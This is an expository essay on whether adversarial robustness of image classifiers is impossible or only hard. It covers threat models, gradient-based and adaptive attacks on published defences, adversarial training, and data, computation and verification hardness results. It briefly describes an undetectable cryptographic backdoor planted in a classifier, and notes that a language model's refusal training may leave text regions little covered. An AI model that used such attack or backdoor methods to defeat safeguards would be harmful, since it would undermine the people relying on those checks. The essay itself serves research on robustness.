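# Is adversarial robustness impossible or only hard? The role of rarely explored regions in trained models

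## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

A machine-learning classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Training adjusts the program's parameters, often many millions of numbers, until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of examples. The developers then check it on a test set of examples not used in training. Modern classifiers do very well on such tests but much worse on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs an attacker has chosen to make the model fail. A model's adversarial robustness is its ability to label such inputs correctly.

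The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the picture to an image classifier called GoogLeNet, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added a faint pattern that changed each colour value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look identical to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the second one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

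Adversarial examples matter wherever someone profits from a model's wrong answer. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, mentions malicious software that its makers alter to evade a security model while keeping it harmful.

### What the attacker may do

Measuring robustness requires a *threat model*, a statement of which changes the attacker may make. Without one, an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and the classifier would be correct to answer "gibbon". The usual threat model allows any change δ whose size is at most some number ε, so the attacker can reach every point in a ball of radius ε around the original input. Two common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between the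 original and changed inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The standard ℓ∞ budget is ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker move every value at once, up or down, by as much as 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the range. The standard ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which limits the combined size of all the changes. The attacker can use it to move every value by a little over 2 steps or to move a single value by half the range.

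Both budgets were already in use when *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted them for a public leaderboard of robust models. The field chose such small budgets so that the correct label should stay the same everywhere in the ε-ball. Croce and colleagues also assume an attacker who knows the model completely. They call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, which seems right, because a real attacker can rotate an image, recolour it or make a new one from scratch, and a good score in the ε-ball does not guarantee robustness to any of these attacks.

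### Why a measured score is only an upper bound

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. There are usually too many allowed changes to test one by one. If each colour value can move up to 8 steps in either direction, it can take 17 settings, so a single CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted variants, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows.

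Researchers measure robustness by attacking the model and counting the inputs for which its output stays correct. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes an attack as the reverse of training. Training uses the gradient of the *loss*, a number that is large when the model's output is wrong, to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the input so that the loss rises.

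If such an attack breaks 40 out of 100 images, robust accuracy on those 100 images is at most 60%. It may be far lower, because a better search might break some of the other 60. Certificates, which are proofs that no allowed change can alter the label, give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but this bound is often well below the true value.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how loose the upper bound can be. They built AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning, and ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, though a defence can defeat it without being robust. Zhang, Schlarmann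 and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a defence that processes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 62% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because the noise and the rule for combining predictions disrupted the gradients that the attack relied on. Zhang and colleagues replaced the rule with a plain average, attacked that easier version, and tested the resulting images on the real defence. Together with some further standard tricks, this reduced its accuracy to 11%.

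Their first attempt had a bug that let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size, which made the defence look worse than it was. A measured robustness score is an upper bound on true robustness only if the attack stays within the threat model.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of this pattern. It examined a defence that pairs every real class with a "dummy" class and trains the model to put attacked images there. The program then converts the dummy label back to the right one. AutoAttack pushes an image away from its true class and into the dummy class, so the attack fails. Yu and colleagues pushed images away from both classes and cut the defence's score from 58.61% to 29.52%. An attack designed with full knowledge of the defence, as this one was, is called an *adaptive attack*. Such tests can't settle whether robustness is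 possible, because a high score doesn't prove that a model is robust and a successful attack shows only that one defence failed.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the training examples small. Nothing in that goal concerns the images next door. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down a goal that does:

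$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an input and y is its correct label, both drawn from the data distribution 𝒟; θ denotes the model's parameters, L the loss, S the set of changes the threat model allows, and 𝔼 the average over the data.

The inner maximisation in the formula represents the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change to an input that raises the loss most while the model stays fixed. The defender then has to solve the outer minimisation, which means finding parameters that make this worst-case loss small on average. *Adversarial training* alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, it runs an attack, replaces each image with its attacked version while keeping the correct label, and adjusts the parameters on those images. If the loss at the worst allowed change really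 is small for some input, no allowed change to that input can fool the model, whatever method an attacker uses.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and, if the result is outside the ball, moves it back in. To check whether PGD was missing points with higher loss, they started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based searches would do no better, but they noted that it does not rule out an isolated point in the ball with higher loss. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% for the most robust model on the RobustBench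 leaderboard at the same perturbation budget.

### Where natural inputs lie

Adversarial training covers small balls around known examples, and most of the input space is far from any of them. Every possible CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. Some parts of that space are full of plausible photographs, and others contain only static. The *probability density* at a point is the probability that the source of the data produces an image within a small volume around that point, divided by the volume. Density is high near ordinary pictures of trucks and practically zero for static, even though filling in the 3,072 values at random would essentially always produce static.

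Many researchers think that natural images lie close to a thin, curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a two-dimensional sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room. This surface is the *data manifold*, and an input or a direction that leaves it is *off-manifold*. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated the dimension of the natural images in each CIFAR-10 class at about 10 by one method and about 20 by another. The second method tends to undercount when samples are few, so the true figure may well be higher than 20, but it would have to be about 150 times as high for natural images to fill the space.

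### Rare pockets or straight lines

When Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in image networks in 2013, they suggested that such inputs lie in pockets of the input space that are so improbable that a test set almost never contains a point from one, yet so finely scattered that one lies beside nearly every test image. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers. Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), turned the comparison into an actual classifier. It labels numbers as positive or negative, and it gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number picked at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier gets a perfect score on a random test. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so an attacker can always find an input that the classifier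 gets wrong. The example proves that a classifier can have a perfect test score and still have adversarial examples near every input. It does not explain why training would produce such pockets, and Szegedy and colleagues had not offered a detailed mechanism either.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that adversarial examples don't require pockets. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε raises the score most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The score then rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average absolute value of the weights. The size of the change in the ℓ∞ norm is ε regardless of n, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to n. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, the score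 rises by about 96m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are of similar size, they typically shift the score by less than 2m.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that popular deep networks, though nonlinear, behave nearly linearly over much of their range, because that makes them easy to train. If so, the step that fools a linear model should also fool a deep network when the gradient of the loss replaces the weights. It does, and they used this single step, the *fast gradient sign method*, to get the panda classified as a gibbon. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one such step with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a neural network that normally made very few mistakes to 89.4%. When they moved further in the same direction, the wrong answers continued over broad stretches, not in the isolated specks one would expect from the rational-number picture.

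Their account also explains the puzzling fact that an image that fools one network often fools another. Networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so changing an image in the same direction causes errors in all of them. When their network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. All this is strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in fine pockets. It is weaker evidence that near-linearity is the main cause, since a third kind of classifier agreed with the network on only 54.3% of shared mistakes, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis left some errors unexplained.

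Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on digits, and it classified almost all of them as digits with high confidence. They concluded that models built from near-linear parts "only behave reasonably on a very thin manifold encompassing the training data". On this view, bad inputs fill nearly all of the input space, rather than the extremely rare pockets proposed earlier.

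### The argument for impossibility

From there it is a short walk to a pessimistic argument, which runs as follows.

1. *Training leaves most of the input space unvisited.* CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the number of possible images of that size has about 7,400 digits. Nearly all of the space consists of rarely explored regions, with few training examples or none.
2. *The model's behaviour there is unconstrained.* No training example penalises a wrong answer in such a place. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a popular article on misconceptions about the subject, mentions a network that classified roughly 70% of random noise samples as horses.
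3. *Such places lie within an attacker's reach of ordinary inputs.* In a standard CIFAR-10 network, Salvatore and colleagues found, the set of images that the network confidently assigns to any one class spreads across about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. They argue that a set so large must pass very close to every image, including images of other things.
4. *Neither more data nor detection can remove them.* A robust model needs more training samples than a merely accurate one, according to the survey by Xiong and colleagues, and the requirement grows with the number of dimensions. A detector that refuses suspicious inputs still hands the attacker something, as Goodfellow points out, since a spammer gains from messages that the filter declines to classify.

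Therefore, the argument concludes, robustness is impossible.

The premise about unvisited space follows almost directly from arithmetic. The other three concern how models generalise, how far an attacker has to go and what remedies can achieve, and any of them could be true of a given year's models without being true of every possible model. A formal case for pessimism also starts from the geometry of high-dimensional data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a bound for one simple synthetic dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, relating a model's error rate to the average distance to its nearest mistake. Goodfellow, whose experiments supply much of the evidence for the argument, did not accept its conclusion. He wrote that adversarial images do not confuse people, so it must be possible to classify them correctly.

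## What "impossible" and "hard" can mean

Goodfellow's reply, that people label adversarial images correctly, rules out only one kind of impossibility. If people can do it, then some rule for turning images into labels is robust. A developer may still have too few examples to learn such a rule, too little computing power to find it, or no way of checking that a model follows it. Researchers have used "impossible" and "hard" for at least six different claims:

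1. No robust classifier exists for the task.
2. A robust classifier exists, but learning it takes far more data than learning an accurate one.
3. A robust classifier exists and the data suffice, but no efficient algorithm can find it or run it.
4. An efficient method exists, but nobody has discovered it or can afford it yet.
5. The classifier makes errors, but attackers have to spend a lot to find them.
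6. The classifier is robust, but nobody can confirm this in a reasonable time.

Only the first claim is about impossibility in the strict sense, because it covers every function from inputs to labels, including functions that nobody could learn or compute. Such theorems exist for certain kinds of data. The other claims are about the resources required, and whether those are too great depends on how much someone has available.

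### The threat model changes the answer

None of these claims is true or false until someone specifies the threat model. In the MNIST digits, each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) points out that an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.5 can turn every pixel the same mid-grey. Every digit then becomes the same grey square, so no classifier, human or machine, can do better than guess, and robustness at that budget is strictly impossible. At ε = 0.3, adversarially trained networks classify about 90% of attacked digits correctly. The usual CIFAR-10 budget, 8/255, is about a sixteenth of 0.5, so the grey-square argument doesn't apply to it.

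At the budgets in between, a failure of training can be mistaken for impossibility. Earlier researchers had found that adversarial training at ε = 0.4 did no better than guessing. Shaeiri and colleagues took a network that had already learned to resist changes of 0.3, trained it for five more passes through the data at 0.4, and measured 90% accuracy at the larger budget. The earlier training had failed because it started from random weights. The 90% figure calls for some caution, because their networks also seemed to learn at budgets of 0.5 and above, where success is impossible, so the attack they used in training must have been missing the grey square. They measured the 90% with a longer attack, but it is still only an upper bound on accuracy against the strongest possible attack.

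At the other extreme, the attacker has no limits. In *The Goodhart Game*, a LessWrong post, John_Maxwell (2019) imagines a model that is 99% accurate and an attacker who owns a second model that is 99.9% accurate, whose errors are uncorrelated with the first model's. The attacker looks for inputs on which the two disagree. Only the weaker model is wrong on 0.01 × 0.999, or about 1%, of inputs, and only the stronger model on 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.1%. So about 10 out of 11 disagreements expose an error in the weaker model. John_Maxwell concludes that solving adversarial examples is "essentially equivalent to getting 100% accuracy on every problem".

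The assumption that errors are uncorrelated matters less than it seems. If the stronger model made mistakes only where the weaker one made the same mistakes, disagreements would be slightly rarer, but each one would be an error by the weaker model. A bigger problem is that the two accuracy figures hold only for inputs like those in the test set. An attacker who searches all possible inputs will mostly find random noise, where neither figure applies and both models may be wrong. The conclusion doesn't need the arithmetic, though, because an attacker who may submit anything needs only one error anywhere, and the second model is just a convenient way to find it.

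The commenter Gurkenglas objected that the argument proves too much. A cat detector that also labels close-ups of the sun as cats is worse than a perfect one, but a close-up of the sun is not an adversarial example, because it is far from any image an attacker would start from. John_Maxwell replied that any input counts as adversarial if someone can find it deliberately and the model gets it wrong. They were assuming different threat models. A classifier that gets 1% of photographs wrong can still have 99% robust accuracy inside an ε-ball, but its accuracy is zero against an attacker who can choose the photograph.

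A threat model can also limit the attacker's knowledge or computing time, in which case errors may exist that the attacker cannot find. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) cites an extreme case from 2022, when Goldwasser and three other cryptographers showed how someone who trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it. Only someone who holds a secret key can then control the output by making a tiny change to the input. The backdoor can place an adversarial example near every input, and nobody without the key can efficiently detect the backdoor.

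### When the data run short

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a gap between accuracy and robustness in a task simple enough to work through by hand. Each input is a list of d numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The vector θ is fixed but unknown to the learner, and g is noise, drawn separately for each coordinate from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The length of θ is √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise level σ is c·d^(1/4), where c is a small constant, so when d is large, the noise in any one coordinate is much larger than the signal.

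One labelled example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label, uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier, and predicts the sign of the score. The signal moves the score in the correct direction in every coordinate, contributing d in total. The noise terms vary in sign and mostly cancel, leaving a contribution of about c²d. If c is small enough, the classifier is right at least 99% of the time.

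An attacker can shift the score far more than the noise does. The worst-case step that Goodfellow and colleagues described for linear classifiers shifts it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Since each weight is mostly noise of size σ, that sum is roughly σd. The shift exceeds the signal, which is about d, once ε is larger than about 1/σ, a threshold that shrinks as d grows. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the shift becomes about εσd/√n. This is smaller than the signal when n is larger than about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

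Schmidt and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough, for any ε up to 1/4. They also proved that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, any learning algorithm's expected robust accuracy is practically no better than a coin toss. The two bounds differ only by the logarithm. The barrier is real but low, because √d is only about 55 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and the factor ε² makes the requirement smaller still.

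The barrier also depends on how the data are distributed. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second task in which every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers still need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1 and needs no extra data. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding such a rounding step to an ordinary network made it almost as robust as the best models of the time at ε = 0.1. CIFAR-10 has no such shortcut, and an adversarially trained network that fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack got only 47% of attacked test images right.

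Much larger gaps are possible in theory. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes a task in which all but one of the coordinates are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary lookup table maps them to the label. The sign of the last coordinate also gives the label, but its value is only a tiny amount δ above or below zero. An ordinary learner reads that sign and is always right. If an attacker sets the last coordinate to zero, the learner has to know the table. Someone who knows the table can ignore the last coordinate, round the others and be perfectly robust to changes smaller than 1, but a learner can only memorise the entries it has seen.

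For 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert's construction needs 23 coordinates. The table has about 4.2 million entries, the learner has seen at most 1.2% of them, and its average robust accuracy is below 51%. Each further coordinate doubles the data required. Prach and Lampert also proved that if a robust classifier exists and the inputs are bounded, exponentially many examples are always enough, because a learner can copy the label of the nearest training example.

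Photographs have more structure than random lookup tables, and how much that helps depends on how many candidate rules the learner has to choose between. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proved that if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computing time needs a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, because each example rules out some of the bad ones. In the first task of Schmidt and colleagues there are in effect about 2^d candidates, so about d examples suffice. In the lookup-table task there are 2^(2^(d−1)) candidates, and even the logarithm of that number is exponential in d.

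For images, Bubeck and colleagues suggest treating each class as the output of a neural network that generates pictures. The amount of data needed then grows roughly in proportion to the generator's number of weights times its number of layers. That is a small amount by the standards of learning theory, but it can be large in practice. For a generator with ten million weights, the guarantee would require far more than 50,000 images, though the true requirement could be lower.

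*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robustness raises the number of examples required in the worst case over all data distributions by at most a constant factor. This is compatible with the earlier results. For ordinary linear classification in d dimensions, a guarantee that holds for every distribution also takes a number of examples proportional to d. Schmidt and colleagues chose a distribution on which ordinary learning is extremely easy. Robust learning there takes about √d examples, which is far more than ordinary learning needs on that distribution but well within the worst case.

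On CIFAR-10, more training data seems to improve robustness. Prach and Lampert tested this with *1-Lipschitz* networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does. This makes robustness easy to certify. If the score for the right class exceeds every other score by more than √2·ε, no change of ℓ2 size ε can alter the answer. They used ε = 36/255, less than a third of the standard ℓ2 limit. With total computation held constant, each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points. More computation on the same data helped much less, and the gains tailed off. The networks were large enough to fit the training images almost perfectly, with certificates for changes as large as 1.

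They also looked for a counterpart to the tiny coordinate that reveals the label. They split the images into 3,072 perpendicular directions, ordered from most to least variation. Removing the first 512 directions left only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network still classified about 85% of test images correctly. An attacker can easily overwrite a signal that faint. The 16 strongest directions carry 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network that used only those classified about 43% of test images correctly.

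When Prach and Lampert kept the 16 strongest directions and the faint ones but removed those in between, ordinary test accuracy was 86% and robust test accuracy was 35%. This is good evidence that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 can rely on signals that a robust model can't use, but it doesn't show that the amount of data needed is exponential. At a gain of five points per doubling of the data, going from 60% to 90% accuracy would take six doublings, or 64 times the data. The true figure would be higher, because their curves flatten near the top.

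### When the computation runs short

A learner may also have enough data but no feasible way to learn from it. In their main result, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn construct such a task. They start with Gaussian noise in d dimensions and secretly pick a few directions. Along each of these, they replace the bell curve with one of two comb-shaped distributions, one for each class. The teeth of one comb fall in the gaps of the other. Both combs have the same mean, variance and averages of many higher powers as the bell curve, so the usual statistics do not distinguish them. Anyone who knows the secret directions can tell which comb an input came from, and a small change to the input cannot move it from one comb to the other.

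They then add one more coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. An ordinary linear classifier learns the task easily from that coordinate. An attacker who can change inputs by more than ρ can erase it, and the learner then has to find the secret directions. A number of examples proportional to d contains enough information to find them. But Bubeck and colleagues proved that any algorithm that learns from averages over the data needs exponentially many averages, even if each is exponentially precise. Such algorithms include logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all neural networks. The proof doesn't cover methods that compare individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour search, though Bubeck and colleagues expected those to fail as well.

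*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses cryptography to remove the restriction to averages. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string of bits into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. In the paper's example, one class consists of the generator's outputs and the other of truly random strings. If the outputs are twice as long as the seeds, they are so sparse that a random string is almost certainly far from all of them. A classifier that compares its input with every possible output is therefore very robust. It is also simple to describe, but it takes exponential time, which makes it useless in practice. By the definition of the generator, no efficient classifier does better than guessing.

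In a second version, a secret key makes the two classes easy to tell apart. An efficient classifier now exists, but learning it from examples would break a standard cryptographic assumption. The key lets its owner recognise only exact outputs of the generator. To classify an altered output, the owner has to try every possible alteration, which is feasible only for a small, fixed number of changed bits. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) noticed this weakness in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* and fixed it with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a reader can undo damage to a message. Their efficient robust classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits, and nobody can efficiently learn any classifier that beats guessing under attack. They assume only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard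 to reverse, and cryptography already requires that assumption.

Degwekar and colleagues sorted learning tasks into five "worlds". These match the first four claims in the list at the start of this section, except that they separate robust classifiers that nobody can run efficiently from ones that nobody can train efficiently. They also proved, in the opposite direction, that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, then the task yields a one-way function, which can be used to encrypt messages. It would be very surprising if a task like telling cats from trucks provided a way to encrypt messages. They therefore suggested, as an optimistic reading, that where natural tasks have robust classifiers, efficient algorithms can find them, but researchers have not yet discovered how.

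This is a good reason to doubt that the cryptographic examples describe photographs, but it is weaker than it looks. The result applies only if one efficient attack defeats every classifier that an efficient learner could produce, and real attackers tailor their changes to the model in front of them. If each classifier were defeated by an attack tailored to it, a task could resist all efficient learners without yielding a one-way function. "Efficient" is also a broad term, covering any running time that grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem, even the hundredth power.

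The faint extra coordinate in these constructions has a realistic counterpart in the low-variance directions that Prach and Lampert found in CIFAR-10. The rest of the signal, hidden by cryptography or a secret choice of directions, has no obvious counterpart, because people easily see what is in the pictures. Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, objects that the tasks of Schmidt and colleagues and of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn spread their data over all d dimensions, whereas Khoury believes that real data often occupy a set of very low dimension. Khoury expects that most practical problems have robust classifiers that can be learned efficiently from few examples, but that no one has found the right algorithm yet.

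That belief is unproven, though the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2017, partly due to extra training data, is at least compatible with it. Other hardness results reveal little about robustness in particular. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a network may need to be exponentially large to classify robustly even when the classes are well separated. But in the same setting, ordinary accuracy also requires exponential size in the worst case, and networks don't need to be that large to achieve it on real data.

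In November 2026, Lange and colleagues proved a positive result for classifiers whose decision boundary stays away from most of the data. For every distance ε, the probability that an input lies within ε of the boundary must be at most Kε, for some fixed number K. Their algorithm learns a classifier that is nearly as accurate as the best one of this kind and about as robust, up to a constant factor. This holds even if the labels are noisy and no classifier of this kind fits them perfectly. If α is the accuracy the learner is willing to give up, and Kε is no larger than about α, the running time is d to a power of roughly K²/α², where d is the number of input dimensions. Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, this matches a known lower bound for algorithms that learn from averages and don't try to be robust, so robustness requires almost no extra computation in this setting.

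Computing exactly how much a polynomial varies within distance ε of an input is NP-hard, which is an obstacle to the obvious approach of fitting a polynomial to the data and penalising it for varying too much near each input. Lange and colleagues instead give the polynomial one extra input, which represents distance, and require it to change at least as fast along the extra input as in any ordinary direction. Every value it can take within distance ε of the original input then lies between its values at distances +ε and −ε. The idea came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they used in the research.

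Their theorem assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, which photographs don't, and it measures changes in the ℓ2 norm. The combs of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn aren't Gaussian, so the two results are consistent. Lange and colleagues note that without any assumption about the inputs, learning such classifiers can take exponentially many examples, for much the same reason as in the lookup-table task. The running time is also far from practical, at d to the hundredth power when K = 1 and α = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result is still evidence that robust learning isn't computationally intractable in general, because the hardness depends on how the data are distributed.

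### When nobody can check

Even if a developer has a robust network, proving that it is robust for a single image means showing that no change in the ε-ball alters its answer. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies the difficulty of this and related problems for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Certifying robustness for these networks is *co-NP-complete*. A successful attack is a short proof that a network is not robust, but nobody knows of a type of short proof that works for every robust network, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

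The difficulty comes from how much a small network can encode. Wurm starts with a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c" and builds a network whose highest possible output is the largest number of clauses that can be true together. Deciding whether the output can reach the total number of clauses therefore means deciding whether the whole formula can be true, a famous problem with no known fast solution. Related questions are harder still, such as whether some patch, pasted onto any image, always forces the same answer. Under standard assumptions, no procedure can settle that question with a manageable number of robustness checks.

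Simplifying the network doesn't remove the problem. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that checking an output condition for every permitted input is co-NP-complete even when the network is only four units wide. The hardness doesn't depend on a few unusual weights either. Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian, who added random noise to every weight and found that exact verification still has no method that is fast on average, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) addresses the same question. Practical tools therefore have to compromise. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a verifier that always reaches an answer may need exponential time, while a faster one uses approximations and sometimes fails to certify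 a robust network.

All these theorems concern verifiers that must work on every network of a given type. A developer needs only one good network and can choose one that is easy to check, such as a 1-Lipschitz network of the kind Prach and Lampert built, where comparing two scores is enough to certify an answer. So the hardness of verification doesn't prove that robustness is unattainable, though certified networks remain much less accurate than ordinary ones. Prach and Lampert designed one architecture and trained it on CIFAR-10 with different loss functions. It reached 93.2% ordinary accuracy with one loss function and 61.7% certified accuracy at their small ℓ2 budget with another.

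## What a rarely explored region is and why models misbehave there

The argument for impossibility begins with two premises: training leaves most of the input space unvisited, and nothing constrains the model there. Whether they are true depends on what counts as a region. A "rarely explored region" can be any of the following:

- *A thinly sampled part of the data manifold.* A photograph of a truck lying on its roof in the snow is a natural image, but CIFAR-10 may contain nothing like it.
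- *An off-manifold direction.* Adding faint static to a photograph of a truck gives an image that no camera would take. More photographs would eventually fill a thin part of the manifold, but they would never supply examples in this direction.
- *An empty decision region.* The units of a network divide the input space into a huge number of small regions, and most of them contain no training example. Two networks trained on the same images divide the space differently, so these regions depend on the network as well as on the data.
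- *Text that one stage of training hardly touched.* A language model may have a word fragment in its vocabulary that almost never occurred in training. It may also know a kind of text well from its main training but have met little of it in the later, smaller stage that teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

### Why examples cannot cover the space

Suppose a developer wants a training example near every possible input. If each coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and the examples form a grid with a spacing of 0.1, each coordinate has about 10 positions, so n dimensions need about 10^n examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the grid would need about 10^3072 examples. Even this grid is coarse, because its spacing is about 25/255, while the standard ℓ∞ budget is 8/255.

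A developer who cares only about natural images has to cover only the data manifold, which is much smaller. If it has 20 dimensions, the same grid needs 10^20 points, 2,000 trillion times the number of training images in CIFAR-10. Those 50,000 images, spread evenly over 20 dimensions, would give fewer than two positions per dimension.

The figure of 20 is rough. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the dimension of CIFAR-10 at between 13 and 26, and that of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs with about 150,000 values each, at between 26 and 43. They measured how quickly the number of neighbours around an image grows with the search radius. In d dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2^d. They checked the method on artificial images from a generator with 10 adjustable inputs,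 and the estimates settled at around 10.

Such estimates can still be far too low. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) describes a synthetic dataset with 70 true dimensions in which some points lie much further from the average than others, as happens with photographs of different contrast. A leading estimator put its dimension at 22.8. If estimators underestimate the dimension of photographs for the same reason, covering the manifold would take far more than 10^20 examples.

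The premise about unvisited space therefore holds, both on the manifold and off it, but a model can do well without covering the space. Pope and colleagues generated pictures of two dog breeds, varying the number of adjustable inputs used to generate them. The more inputs they used, the more training examples a network needed to reach a given test error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side hardly changed the number of examples needed.

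The 10^3072 figure is not relevant to ordinary accuracy, because test images lie on the manifold too. Even 10^20 overstates how many examples a network needs. Networks learn CIFAR-10 from 5,000 images per class, so they must give correct answers in many places where they have no close example. However, an attacker can leave the manifold, and the model's behavior there depends on how training affects it in directions the data doesn't cover.

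### The weights that training leaves alone

A linear classifier is simple enough to answer this exactly. Its score is the weighted sum w·x, and the sign of the score gives the predicted label. For an example x with label y, which is +1 or −1, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w L(y\, w\cdot x) = y\,L'(y\, w\cdot x)\; x$$

Everything in front of the final x is a single number, so each training step adds multiples of training examples to the weights. Suppose all the examples lie in a *subspace*, a flat set such as a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space. Multiples and sums of points in a subspace stay in it, so training can change only the part of w that lies in the subspace. The rest of w keeps its random initial values.

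These leftover weights have no effect on any input in the subspace, because the data are zero in those directions. Neither training loss nor test accuracy depends on them, so a developer who tests only on natural data would never notice them.

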